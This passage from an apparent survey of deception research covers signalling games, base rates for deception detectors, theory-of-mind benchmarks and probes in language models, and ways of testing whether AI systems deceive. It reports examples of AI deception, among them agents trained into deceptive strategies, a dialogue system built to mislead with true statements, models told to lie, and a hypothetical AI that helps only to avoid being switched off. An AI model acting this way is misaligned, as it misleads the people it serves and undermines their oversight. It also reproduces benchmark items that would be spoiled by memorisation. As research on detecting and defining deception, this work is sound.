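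The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* discusses what to call a false signal once everyone expects it. For example, a predator may copy its prey's mating signal. Once the prey have adapted, the signal is equally likely to come from a mate or a predator, so it no longer changes what they believe. Under the definition adopted here, the predator is no longer deceiving them, because it causes no false belief. It still harms the prey, because they have lost a useful signal.

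Lies can also be too predictable to work. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, analyse a sender who always wants the receiver to believe a number is higher than it is, such as a seller rating a car's quality from 0 to 1. The seller's penalty for exaggerating grows as the rating moves further from the truth. For low-quality cars, the seller inflates each rating by a predictable amount, so a rational buyer can subtract it and recover the true quality. But ratings stop at 1, which limits how much the seller can exaggerate the quality of better cars. All cars above some boundary get the top rating, and the buyer learns only that the quality is above that boundary.

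If b measures how far the seller's wishes differ from the buyer's, and k measures how costly it is to exaggerate, the boundary can't be higher than

1 − (b/k)(1 − e^(−k/b))

With b = 1/8 and k = 0.1, this limit is about 0.31, so the buyer can be sure of the quality of at most the worst 31% of cars. If k is ten times b, the limit rises to about 0.9. Making lies more expensive therefore protects the buyer, even though the seller still exaggerates.

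Zhang and Zhu call the range above the boundary deceivable. The term seems too strong, because a buyer who knows that the top rating covers many different cars is uncertain but has no false belief. She can reduce the uncertainty by investigating. In one of their examples, the receiver gets evidence about which half of a range contains the truth. The evidence is correct 90% of the time, and it cuts the receiver's expected loss from 0.04 to 0.02.

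### Lying about marbles

Real people seem to weigh how likely a claim is and what the speaker gains from it, though not as perfect Bayesians would. Oey, Schachner and Vul tested this in *Designing good deception* with a two-player game. One player draws ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and reports how many were red. The other can see the mix in the box but not the draw, and either accepts the report or calls it a lie.

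If the reported number is 8 and the other player accepts it, the reporter scores 8 and the other player 2. If the other player calls it a lie and is right, he gains 8 and the reporter loses 8. If he is wrong, he loses 8 and the reporter still scores 8. A good lie therefore has to be high enough to be worth telling but still low enough for the other player to believe.

Oey and colleagues compared people with models that differ in what they assume about the opponent. A lie detector that knows only the odds would challenge any unlikely number, high or low. One that also considers the liar's motives would challenge high numbers, since nobody gains by reporting too few red marbles. The recursive version of this detector works out what a rational liar would say to a rational detector who is also thinking about the liar.

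In the first experiment, 193 students played 40 rounds each against a computer, taking turns in the two roles. Half the marbles were red. The students mostly inflated their reports when they had drawn fewer than five red marbles, and they challenged reports more often as the reported number rose. Both results fit the models that take account of the other player's motives.

In the second experiment, Oey and colleagues varied the share of red marbles and no longer told players after each round whether the other player had lied or challenged them. They analysed the results of 71 students. The table shows the reported number at which the students were as likely to challenge a report as to accept it.

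| Red marbles in the box | Even chance of a challenge |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2 |
| 50% | 7.3 |
| 80% | 8.8 |

These shifts make sense because the chance of drawing seven or more red marbles is about 88% if four-fifths of the marbles are red, but less than 0.1% if only a fifth are. The liars adjusted too, and stopped inflating their numbers at around 3, 5 and 7 in the three conditions.

This is good evidence that people consider both prior probability and motive. It is weaker evidence for recursion, because the computer's strategy was fixed and the students could have done well with a simple idea of how it behaved. The students also knew the exact odds and the motive. Teo and colleagues note that, outside such games, people often detect lies no better than chance.

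### Why most alarms can be false

The students knew that their opponent had a reason to lie in most rounds. In many settings deception is rare, and then even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 conversations involve deception and that a detector is right 90% of the time about both deceptive and honest ones:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
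| Honest | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Suppose 1% of statements are deceptive, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of deceptive statements and 90% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 statements, it flags 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 990 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms are correct, so a flagged statement has about an 8% chance of being deceptive, not 90%. The detector is still useful, because an alarm raises the chance of deception from 1% to about 8%, and no alarm lowers it to about 0.1%.

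The same reasoning applies to Bob's empty drawer. Every deceiver gives a false report, but so do 10% of honest speakers. If 5% of speakers are deceivers, 34% of false reports come from deceivers. If only 1% were deceivers, that share would be 9%.

Catching more deceivers would barely increase the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the detector caught all 100 of them, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. Reducing false alarms helps much more. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.9% of honest conversations. The same arithmetic applies to detectors for language models, although *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) focuses specifically on deception that depends on inferences about the target's state of mind.

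A second detector can also help if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose it is also right 90% of the time and checks the 1,080 flagged conversations. It would flag 81 of the deceptive ones and 99 of the honest ones, so 45% of the remaining alarms would be correct. In practice the errors may well be correlated, since both detectors could flag an honest but confused speaker.

The right response to an alarm depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An 8% chance of deception may justify opening the drawer to check, but it wouldn't justify accusing Ann and would rarely justify a grim trigger. If 1% of partners were deceivers, and a defence like Alon and colleagues' caught all of them but also flagged half of the honest ones, about 98% of the partners it broke off with would be honest.

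The share of deceivers is hard to estimate because successful deceptions aren't counted. If only one in three deceptions is discovered, a recorded rate of 1% means a true rate of 3%, and about 22% of the alarms from the detector in the table would be correct.

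## Testing whether a language model tracks what others believe

ViewGen's programmers built in a record of each speaker's beliefs. A language model has no such built-in record and learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It may have learned to keep a record of beliefs, because predicting a story requires predicting what the characters will do. Or it may have learned only that in stories about moved objects, someone usually looks in the wrong place. In either case, it would answer "in the drawer" when we ask where Bob will look, so a test has to distinguish between the two.

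### Building a sound test

A sound test does five things:

1. It varies who saw what and keeps the rest of the story the same.
2. It includes versions in which the character's belief is true. Otherwise a model could pass by always naming the old location.
3. It asks about nested beliefs as well as beliefs about the world.
4. It asks whether the characters share a belief, which doesn't follow from what each of them believes.
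5. It changes the names, the wording and the order in which the story mentions things. The answers should stay the same.

In one test item, Bob puts a key in a drawer while he and Ann are facing each other, and Ann later moves it to her coat. Bob may be out when she moves it, or he may watch through the window without Ann noticing. Ann may instead see his reflection in a mirror as he watches, without his realising that she has seen him. Or Bob may be in the room with her, each in full view of the other.

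| Question | Bob is out | Bob watches, unnoticed | Ann secretly sees Bob watching | Both are in the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the key? | coat | coat | coat | coat |
| Where does Bob think it is? | drawer | coat | coat | coat |
| Where does Ann think Bob thinks it is? | drawer | drawer | coat | coat |
| Where does Bob think Ann thinks he thinks it is? | drawer | drawer | drawer | coat |
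| Do they share a belief about where it is? | no | no | no | yes |

A model that always gives the key's real location gets six of the twelve "think" questions right, and so does a model that always answers "drawer". A model that counts a belief as shared whenever both people hold it will answer incorrectly in the two stories where Bob watches through the window.

A model should get credit only if it answers every version of a question correctly, because an average score can hide failure on one version. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested Mistral-7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters, on BigToM, a set of stories that each come in a true-belief and a false-belief version. The model chose the right belief in 95% of the true-belief stories but only 33% of the false-belief ones, where it usually reported the facts instead of what the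 character believed. Its average of 64% looks better than guessing, but it got both versions right only 31% of the time.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) notes that models also do worse on a paraphrased version of ToMi, a widely used set of questions modelled on the Sally-Anne task.

### Early results and worn-out benchmarks

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the first round of this debate, which concerned models that are now several generations old. Michal Kosinski had an assistant write 40 new false-belief tasks, so that models could not have memorised them, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman made small changes to tasks of this kind that removed the false belief. In one standard task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and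 GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that the person could now see the popcorn. James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a wider range of tests.

Simple tasks no longer distinguish between good models. GPT-4 already got both versions right in 97% of the BigToM stories when asked what the character believes. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no mistakes on the short items in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), in which a character sees one person, but not another, paint a cup.

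Benchmarks with more levels of nesting were supposed to be harder, but many of their questions are easier than they look. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, measure this by counting events instead of counting how often a question contains the word "thinks". Take the question of where Bob thinks Ann thinks he thinks the key is. It contains two shorter ones: where Bob thinks it is, and where Bob thinks Ann thinks it is. For each of the three, we find the latest event that settles the answer. If s₁ to s_k are the events for a question with k levels, its effective order is the number of different events among them:

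r = |{s₁, …, s_k}| ≤ k

If Bob is out when Ann moves the key, a single event answers all three questions: Bob putting the key in the drawer in front of her. The question therefore has an effective order of 1, even though it has three levels. An effective order of 3 requires a story with more events. Suppose Bob secretly watches Ann move the key to her coat, then moves it to the shed while she is out. He thinks the key is in the shed, he thinks Ann thinks it is in her coat, and he thinks Ann thinks he thinks it is in the drawer. A different event determines each of these beliefs.

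You and colleagues applied the measure to the most deeply nested questions in three existing benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Levels in the question | Average effective order | Questions that need every level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

In 85% of the four-level Hi-ToM questions, the correct answer is also the answer to a shallower question or the object's real location, so a model can answer them correctly without tracking all four levels. Hi-ToM also includes each of its 600 questions in two formats, and for 138 of them the official answer differs between formats. A model that gives the same answer in both formats therefore can't score above 88.5% on the full release, so scores in the 80s may be close to the maximum.

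The audit also weakens Winnie Street and colleagues' well-known claim, based on a test called MoToMQA, that language models match adults on higher-order theory of mind. Among the test's statements published as above the third level, You and colleagues found none that requires reasoning through every level it mentions. Some of the stories state the nested belief outright.

### Where current models stand

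To replace these benchmarks, You and colleagues built HopToM. They decided who would see what and which event would settle each level before writing the stories. Each of HopToM's 1,000 main questions requires reasoning about every level it mentions. The table shows the percentage of these questions that each of four recent models answered correctly when asked directly, without extended reasoning.

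| Model | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels | 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

Two of the models do slightly better at five levels of nesting than at four, but this probably isn't real skill. Deeper nesting goes with earlier events, so a model that names an early location may be right by accident.

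These scores understate what the models can do. On the half of the benchmark written as ordinary narrative, extended reasoning greatly improved average accuracy, to 60.5% at four levels and 57.9% at five. In a small pilot, people answered 33.3% of the questions correctly overall and about 9% at four and five levels. They could not reread the stories, though, so this doesn't show that the models are better than people.

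Accuracy also depends on what the question is about. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2025 a set of 895 short stories with a list of what each character believes, and asked them to classify every belief. The figures are percentages of correct classifications.

| Question about each belief | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many levels does it have? | 96.2 | 95.6 | 95.2 |
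| Is it true? | 86.5 | 85.0 | 82.7 |
| Does the story state it or imply it? | 89.0 | 87.6 | 83.4 |
| How did the character come by it? | 86.7 | 84.1 | 83.0 |
| Is it private, shared or public? | 66.9 | 71.3 | 66.9 |

The models had the most trouble tracking which characters have access to what information, and most did worse on "shared" beliefs in particular. "Shared" here describes how information is distributed among the characters, which is weaker than the definition of shared belief that requires endless levels of belief about belief. The models' difficulty with the weaker notion suggests they would also struggle with the stronger one. Testing that requires items like the last row of the key table.

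Bawatneh and colleagues also had models write out the characters' beliefs. In one of their examples, which is close to the key story, Alice moves a ball while Bob is away. A model can correctly say that Bob will look in the old place and still get wrong what Bob thinks Alice believes. Of nine models, Gemma 3 27B was second best at writing out beliefs but last at answering ordinary questions about the stories, so the two tests measure somewhat different things.

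The absolute scores for writing out beliefs are less informative. The best score was 61.6 out of 100, but another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference lists, and it scored only 72.9 against human annotators. Replacing the model that judged the answers also raised scores by 14 to 19 points.

### When the belief contradicts the facts

In all these tests, the model reads about someone else's belief, but a user may also state a false belief of his own. Suppose Bob tells an assistant, "I believe the key is in the drawer," and then asks whether he believes it. The correct answer is yes, even if the assistant has information that the key is gone, which it can then share with him.

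In their preprint *Belief in the Machine* (2024), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called KaBLE. When asked to confirm that a speaker who said "I believe that p" held that belief, models often corrected p instead if it was false. The models did best at verifying statements like "I know that p" (92.1%) and plain assertions (91.2%). Suzgun and colleagues suggest that such statements are easier to handle because they presume their own truth. When p was false, the models rejected it less often after "I know that" than in a plain fact-check.

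An assistant that makes the first mistake fails to distinguish Bob's belief from the facts. It may still give him the right information about the key, but it can't explain why he went to the drawer. The models were from the GPT-4o generation. Good results on stories about third parties don't show how a newer model would do here, because the difficulty arises when the user holds the belief.

### Looking inside the model

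A model's answers alone don't show how it reached them. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and change some of them to see whether the answer changes.

Zhu and colleagues first used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. They gave Mistral-7B a story and a statement, such as that a pitcher contains oat milk, and trained probes to tell whether the statement was true in the story and whether the main character believed it. Probes on many parts of the model could tell whether the statement was true. Probes on most parts could not tell whether the character believed it, but those on one group in the middle layers could, with over 80% accuracy.

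They then pushed the activations in the direction that meant "the character believes this and it is false". The results were as follows:

| Model and story type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, false belief | 33% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B, true belief | 95% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B, both versions right | 31% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, false belief | 47% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-7B, true belief | 73% | 63% |
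| DeepSeek-7B, both versions right | 37% | 38% |

Pushing in a random direction changed little, so this particular direction does affect how the models answer. Pushing along it seems to have improved Mistral's belief tracking. The last row suggests that it mostly made DeepSeek more likely to answer as if the character were mistaken, whether or not she was.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes more of the procedure in a larger model, Llama 3 70B. In the test stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model appears to label each character, container and drink as first or second in the story, and to store the character's and container's labels with the drink. When a question names a character and a container, the model uses their labels to find the right drink's label, then uses that label to retrieve the drink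 itself. The paper calls each of these steps a lookback.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Prakash and colleagues copied a model's activations from one story into another. In the source story, the correct answer is tea, which is the first drink. In the target story, the first drink is beer, the second is coffee, and the correct answer is coffee. When they copied the activations just before the answer in the late layers, the model answered "tea". When they did so in earlier layers, it answered "beer", which is wrong in the target story and doesn't appear in the source story. That makes sense if the activations at that stage encoded that the answer was the first drink, but the model had not yet looked up what that drink was.

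Prakash and colleagues also changed who could see whom by copying the activations for a sentence saying that one character could watch the other into a story where she couldn't. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink she would have seen. They ran these experiments on 80 cases of each kind that the model had already answered correctly, so the results explain how it reaches correct answers but don't measure how often it does.

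Steele and colleagues looked for where a model separates belief from reality. They told models of 7 and 14 billion parameters that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. One part of the activations held the colour. Changing it altered answers about Anna's belief and the real cup almost equally, so it doesn't mark the colour as believed or real. Another part, active where the question is asked, selected which colour to report. Copying that part in from an unrelated sentence about someone's belief made the model switch from the real colour to the believed one every time.

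In one model, OLMo-2-7B, removing the selecting part reduced correct answers about the believed colour from 95.6% to zero. Removing the corresponding part for reality reduced correct answers about the real cup from 100% to 2.2%. Removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

These experiments also show that probes need care, because the information a probe finds may not be what produces the model's answer. Steele and colleagues trained a probe that could tell with perfect accuracy, from the word "blue" itself, whether the colour was a belief or a fact, but the part of the model that held the colour at that word did not select the answer.

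### Tracking or pattern matching?

Sceptics such as Ullman argue that models exploit regularities in familiar tasks, and plenty of evidence supports this. In the tests by Steele and colleagues, models with 3 billion parameters often just repeated the last colour mentioned or answered unreliably. The audit by You and colleagues shows that a model may need only shallow reasoning to score well even on deeply nested questions.

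The experiments on activations make it hard to argue that models only recall similar stories. Nothing in either drink story would lead a model to recall "beer" as the answer. Steele and colleagues also found that changing which painter the observer saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer about her belief in 99% of cases. When the text stated what she believed, adding a sentence about what she saw had no effect. They cite a study of 41 models, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which found that larger models are more sensitive to what characters know, and that word statistics don't fully explain how people respond to the same stories.

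The models still seem to have learned something narrower than a general understanding of belief. The stories in these experiments were short and came from templates. In two open models that You and colleagues examined, many wrong answers to nested questions were correct answers to shallower ones. With four levels of nesting, such answers made up 75% of Gemma 4's errors and half of Qwen3's. For example, when asked where Bob thinks Ann thinks he thinks the key is, a model might say where Bob thinks Ann thinks it is. It does look up an event in the story, but the wrong one. The most plausible reading is that models work out what a character believes from what she saw, but that this method becomes unreliable as characters' views of each other diverge.

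Ullman's tasks may also test more than the ability to track beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that many errors of this kind come from misunderstanding the situation. A model that doesn't recognize that people can see through a transparent bag will be wrong about what a person believes is inside, even if it handles beliefs well.

Another objection, which *MuSeToM* (2026) cites from Matthew Riemer and colleagues, is that predicting what someone believes is different from adapting to it. The difference matters if belief means a state that guides action. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests the practical side by having models plan actions that give others particular beliefs. Older models did worse when the goal was a belief about a belief than when it was a belief about the world, while newer models did about equally well on both. All of them did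 better when they only had to change the state of the world.

### Programs that keep an explicit record

If language models are better at reading a story than at following nested beliefs through it, a designer can divide the work between a model and an ordinary program. In HopTrace, by You and colleagues, a language model reads the story once and records, for each event, who saw it, who saw them see it, and whose belief changed. This record is much like the event models of dynamic epistemic logic. The program then uses it to answer questions about the story. For each level of nesting, it searches back from the latest event until it finds one that determines the belief at that level.

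With extended reasoning, HopTrace raised average accuracy from 60.5% to 83.2% at four levels and from 57.9% to 85.8% at five. At two levels, it was no more accurate than TimeToM, an existing method that asks the model many separate questions. But HopTrace used about 4,200 tokens (pieces of text) per story, while TimeToM used about 86,000.

You and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Accuracy fell by 23.5 points when the record listed who was present but not who knew about whom. When they gave the program a correct record for a sample of 90 questions, it answered all of them correctly, compared with 73.1% when models wrote the records. The errors in that sample therefore came from reading the story, not from reasoning about the beliefs.

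*The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026) proposes a theory, ToM-U, of how people build such a record. Bayesian theory of mind usually starts with a set of possible beliefs, whereas ToM-U derives them from what information a person has encountered, in what order, and from whom. It represents this history as a graph that links people to pieces of information. Bob's history includes putting the key in the drawer and hearing Ann's assurance, but not Ann taking the key, so the graph supports the belief that the key is still there. A lodger who has never heard of the key has no link to it, so ToM-U distinguishes having no belief about the key from having a false one.

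To find out what someone believes, ToM-U proposes one candidate at a time and scores how well it explains the person's behaviour, from 0 to 1. With scores f₁, f₂ and so on, its confidence after n candidates is

C = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − f_n)

In the demonstration, it stops and returns the best candidate once confidence exceeds 0.9. If it runs out of attempts with confidence below 0.5, it rejects all the candidates and relies less on the links behind them in future.

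Gurney and Marsella illustrate this with Ullman's popcorn example, in which a trusted friend has told Sam that a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn and that she should ignore the label. ToM-U infers that Sam expects popcorn, with a confidence of 0.94. If it ignores both her trust and the friend's instruction, it infers that she expects chocolate, with a confidence of 0.75. Gurney and Marsella set the numbers by hand to show that the parts of ToM-U work together, so the example is not evidence about how people or language models reason.

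The confidence formula would also fail to distinguish lies from mistakes. Suppose "Ann is lying" and "Ann is mistaken" each explain her statement with a score of 0.7. Then C = 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91, which is enough to stop, even though the two explanations score equally. Gurney and Marsella acknowledge that C measures whether the behaviour makes sense, not whether the chosen explanation is right. A program deciding whether to accuse Ann also needs to compare the scores.

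BEDA, a system that Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BEDA*, built and tested, uses beliefs to decide what to say. Its designers supply a list of possible facts. A small trained network estimates which are true and which the other party knows, the program picks suitable ones, and a language model puts them into words. If a is the speaker, b the listener and E a fact, the rules are:

- Cooperative: P_a(E) ≥ 1 − ε and P_a(K_b E) ≥ 1 − ε. The speaker is nearly certain that E is true and that the listener knows it.
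- Adversarial: P_a(E) ≥ 1 − ε and P_a(¬K_b E) ≥ 1 − ε. The speaker is nearly certain that E is true and that the listener does not know it.

Li and colleagues tested the adversarial rule in a game where a homeowner tries to steer a burglar to the wrong container. They tested the cooperative rule in a game where two players look for a mutual friend. The table shows some of the success rates, in percent. In the "random" column, the program replaced its estimates with random ones.

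| Game and language model | No estimates | Random | BEDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar, GPT-4.1-nano | 52.7 | 59.3 | 73.3 |
| Burglar, GPT-3.5 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 86.9 |
| Burglar, Qwen2.5 14B | 80.2 | 80.9 | 92.7 |
| Friend, GPT-3.5 | 10.7 | 14.3 | 41.1 |
| Friend, GPT-4 | 75.0 | 75.1 | 82.5 |
| Friend, Qwen2.5 7B | 33.3 | 15.9 | 31.9 |

BEDA helped all seven models in the burglar game, by 5.0 to 20.6 points, and the comparison with random estimates shows that the accuracy of its estimates matters. The evidence from the friend game is weaker. The average gain was 9.3 points, but most of it came from GPT-3.5, and the other four models gained about 4 points on average. In a third game, a negotiation over camping supplies, BEDA got the best deals with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though its estimates of the other side's preferences were right only 74% of the time.

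The cooperative rule is meant to limit the speaker to common ground, but it checks only that the listener knows the fact, not that the two of them share it. The adversarial rule has a more serious gap. The homeowner wants the burglar to be mistaken, but the formal model can't represent this because K_b stands for knowledge, not belief.

The adversarial rule also selects only facts the speaker believes, so BEDA is designed to mislead people with true statements rather than lies. But the language model can add claims of its own, so a reply can contain a falsehood even when the selected fact is true. In one printed example, the watch is in a resin container, and the homeowner tells the burglar that the other container is "the safer choice".

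## Testing whether an AI system deceives

A program that works out what Bob believes can use the result to correct him or to mislead him. Suppose an assistant tells Bob that the key is in the drawer (p), and the key is gone. To show that the assistant deceived him, a tester has to establish four conditions:

1. The assistant treats p as false.
2. It says or does something that suggests p.
3. It does this in order to be believed.
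4. Bob comes to believe p, or keeps believing it.

Without condition 1, the assistant may be mistaken. Without condition 3, it may be repeating something it learned to say, regardless of the effect on Bob. If only condition 4 is missing, the assistant tried to deceive Bob and failed. An assistant with no view about p can also deceive Bob by bullshitting, but most tests are designed to detect a belief that p is false.

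| Kind of test | Treats p as false | Suggests p | In order to be believed | Hearer believes p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out a small game completely | yes, or at least does not believe p | yes | yes | yes |
| Asking a model under pressure and again without it | yes, if its answers are consistent | yes | assumed | not tested |
| Reading a model's activations | at best | read from the transcript | no | not tested |
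| Observing agents at work | sometimes | yes | sometimes | sometimes |
| Having a model persuade people | partly | yes | follows from its instructions | yes |

### Belief and intention as ways of acting

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, define deception without looking inside the agent. A structural causal game is an influence diagram whose arrows stand for causes and observations. We can therefore change one part of the game, such as what an agent sees, and work out what everyone would then do. The definitions depend on such changes:

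- An agent believes p if it acts as though it knew that p was true, and would have acted differently had it known that p was false.
- An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting. Had the effect been guaranteed anyway, it would have chosen something else.
- An agent S deceives an agent T about p if S intends to bring about T's decision, T believes p, p is false, and S does not believe p.

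In their main example, a defender is strong with probability 90% and weak with probability 10%. It knows which it is, but the attacker doesn't. The defender either defends or retreats, and the attacker sees this and decides whether to attack. The attacker scores 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The defender scores 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for doing what suits it, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. These are the defender's scores:

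| Defender's policy | Attacker's policy | If strong | If weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defends | Attacks only if the defender retreats | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Retreats when weak | Attacks only if the defender retreats | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Always defends | Never attacks | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Retreats when weak | Never attacks | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

The first row is an equilibrium. The defender earns 2.9 by always defending, compared with 2.8 for honestly retreating when weak. The attacker learns nothing from seeing the defender defend, so it does best to leave the defender alone. This earns the attacker 0.9 on average, while attacking would earn it 0.1.

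Now suppose that the defender is in fact weak:

1. The attacker believes that the defender is strong. It holds off, as it would if it knew this, and it would attack if it knew the truth.
2. The defender intends the attacker to hold off. If the attacker never attacked anyway, honesty would earn the defender 3.0 instead of 2.9, so it would retreat when weak.
3. The defender does not believe that it is strong, because it would defend whatever it knew.

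The weak defender therefore deceives the attacker. The definition also excludes two kinds of innocent mistake. If a submarine sends another the true location of a minefield and noise garbles the message, the sender misleads the other submarine unintentionally. A tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time and makes a wrong call in good faith is not deceiving anyone, because the umpire believes the call.

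Two of the verdicts are harder to accept. The attacker knows that every defender defends, so it should be, and is, 90% sure that this one is strong. The signal gives it no new false belief, just as hearing "drawer" gave Bob none when everyone always said it. The weak defender deceives the attacker only in the sense that it preserves a mistake that an honest retreat would have corrected. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that treating belief as all or nothing may be less precise than measuring it by degrees.

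The other awkward result is that a strong defender that can see its own strength doesn't count as believing it is strong either, because it would have defended in any case. And a weak defender that wrongly took itself to be strong would count as a deceiver. That seems tolerable, since an agent that would send the same signal whatever it knew is closer to bullshitting than to making an honest mistake.

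*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) gives an earlier definition that leaves out the deceiver's beliefs. Roughly, an agent has an incentive to deceive another about some fact if its best strategy changes the other's decision, would not do so if the other could see the fact, and leaves the other acting differently from someone who had seen it. In the main example, an AI system that would rather not help people helps them anyway, because helping earns it 9 points, while refusing would get it switched off and earn it −9. The definition also covers an AI system that keeps a human from information the system itself lacks. That breadth may suit safety-critical applications, but the definition can't distinguish agents that deceive from those that only block access to information.

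In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) turned the 2023 definition into an automatic check. For every possible state of a game, the check works out whether one agent intends the other's decision, what each believes and what is true. They ran it during training and rejected any strategy that failed. They tested this in the game above and in another where one agent advises a second on which of three numbers to bet on. In both games, an agent trained without the check learned to deceive, while one trained with it found the best honest strategy.

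A comparison method, cutting the causal path from the agent's action to the other's decision during training, also prevented deception. But in the betting game the agent then learned nothing, because good advice also influences the other's decision.

The check works because the games have only a few states. Nobody can list every state for a language model or write down its payoffs. Ward and colleagues also concede that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions.

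### Deception or error?

Some philosophers avoid the difficulty by defining AI deception without referring to the deceiver's beliefs. Christian Tarsney counts a statement as deceptive if it tends to move people away from what they would believe if they had all the relevant information and enough time to think. Leonard Dung counts a system as capable of deception if it causes false beliefs because those beliefs serve its goals. In his account, having a goal means only that the goal helps to explain the system's behaviour.

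Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (work in progress, 2026), objects that such definitions can count an honest mistake as deception. In one example, Mary believes it is Tuesday when it is Monday, because her phone shows the wrong date. John laughs at her for getting the day wrong, so she shows him the phone to stop him belittling her, and he comes to believe her. Mary meets both definitions, because she has moved John away from the truth and his false belief serves her goal, even though she was honestly mistaken.

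Thormann gives a similar case for a language model. There is no seahorse emoji, but people on internet forums have claimed that there is one, and a model trained on their posts represents the claim as true. When a user asks for a source, the model convinces her by linking to a forum. If the model has the goal of pleasing users, both definitions again apply, even though its answer agrees with everything it has learned.

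Tarsney replies that a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous whatever happens inside it. Thormann agrees but thinks the most worrying system is one that adapts to what its listener already believes, which it can do only if it represents those beliefs. The distinction also affects how to fix the problem, because better training data would correct the emoji model's mistake but would not help with a model that already represented the truth.

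Thormann's own definition keeps the structure of the traditional one but requires less than human beliefs and desires. A "g-belief" and a "g-desire" are any internal states that exist because they work together to guide behaviour, and that can be recombined to produce different behaviour. Even a thermostat has g-beliefs and g-desires about temperature, but it can't deceive anyone, because deceiving requires a g-desire that someone else believe something false and a g-belief that the behaviour will bring this about. Ward and colleagues' 2023 definition also avoids the objection. It uses behaviour to determine what a system believes, but it requires that the deceiver not hold the false belief it causes.

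Researchers need examples of lies to build a detector that reads deception from a network's activations. A false output is a lie only if the network believes otherwise, so they have to attribute beliefs to the network before they have a tool for finding them. A belief also may not correspond to any one pattern of activity. For example, a chess program can rate one move above another as a result of its whole search, without any single part storing that preference.

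Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four requirements for treating a pattern inside a model as a belief. The pattern should be accurate where the model answers competently, be consistent with the model's other beliefs, take a similar form across subjects, and help produce the model's output. The last requirement matters most for deception, and a probe alone can't show that a pattern meets it. A probe may also seem to detect truth when it is detecting what people commonly accept.

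Changing the activations gives better evidence. Thormann cites an experiment in which Wannan Yang and colleagues (2024) told models either to lie or to be honest about true and false statements. In the last layers of models that could lie, the instruction to lie made the activations for true statements resemble those that false statements otherwise produced. Replacing these activations with ones from honest runs made the answers honest. This suggests that the models represent what is true separately from what to do about it, but not that they consider the listener. To test that, Thormann proposes looking for a representation of the listener acquiring a false belief and checking whether disrupting it makes the model worse at deceiving.

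### Asking the same question with and without pressure

A simpler method treats a model's belief as whatever it consistently says when it has no reason to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built 1,500 test cases on this idea. Each concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and gives the model a reason to misstate it, for example in a press statement. The test has three steps:

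1. The model responds under pressure.
2. It answers neutral questions about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions check that the belief is stable.
3. Another language model works out which answer each response commits it to, and a program compares them.

The model lied if its statement contradicts its belief, and it was mistaken if its belief contradicts the facts. A model can therefore be honest but wrong, or lie but accidentally say something true, like Sartre's prisoner. The benchmark doesn't count evasive answers as lies. It also doesn't count statements about which the model has no consistent belief, so it leaves out bullshit.

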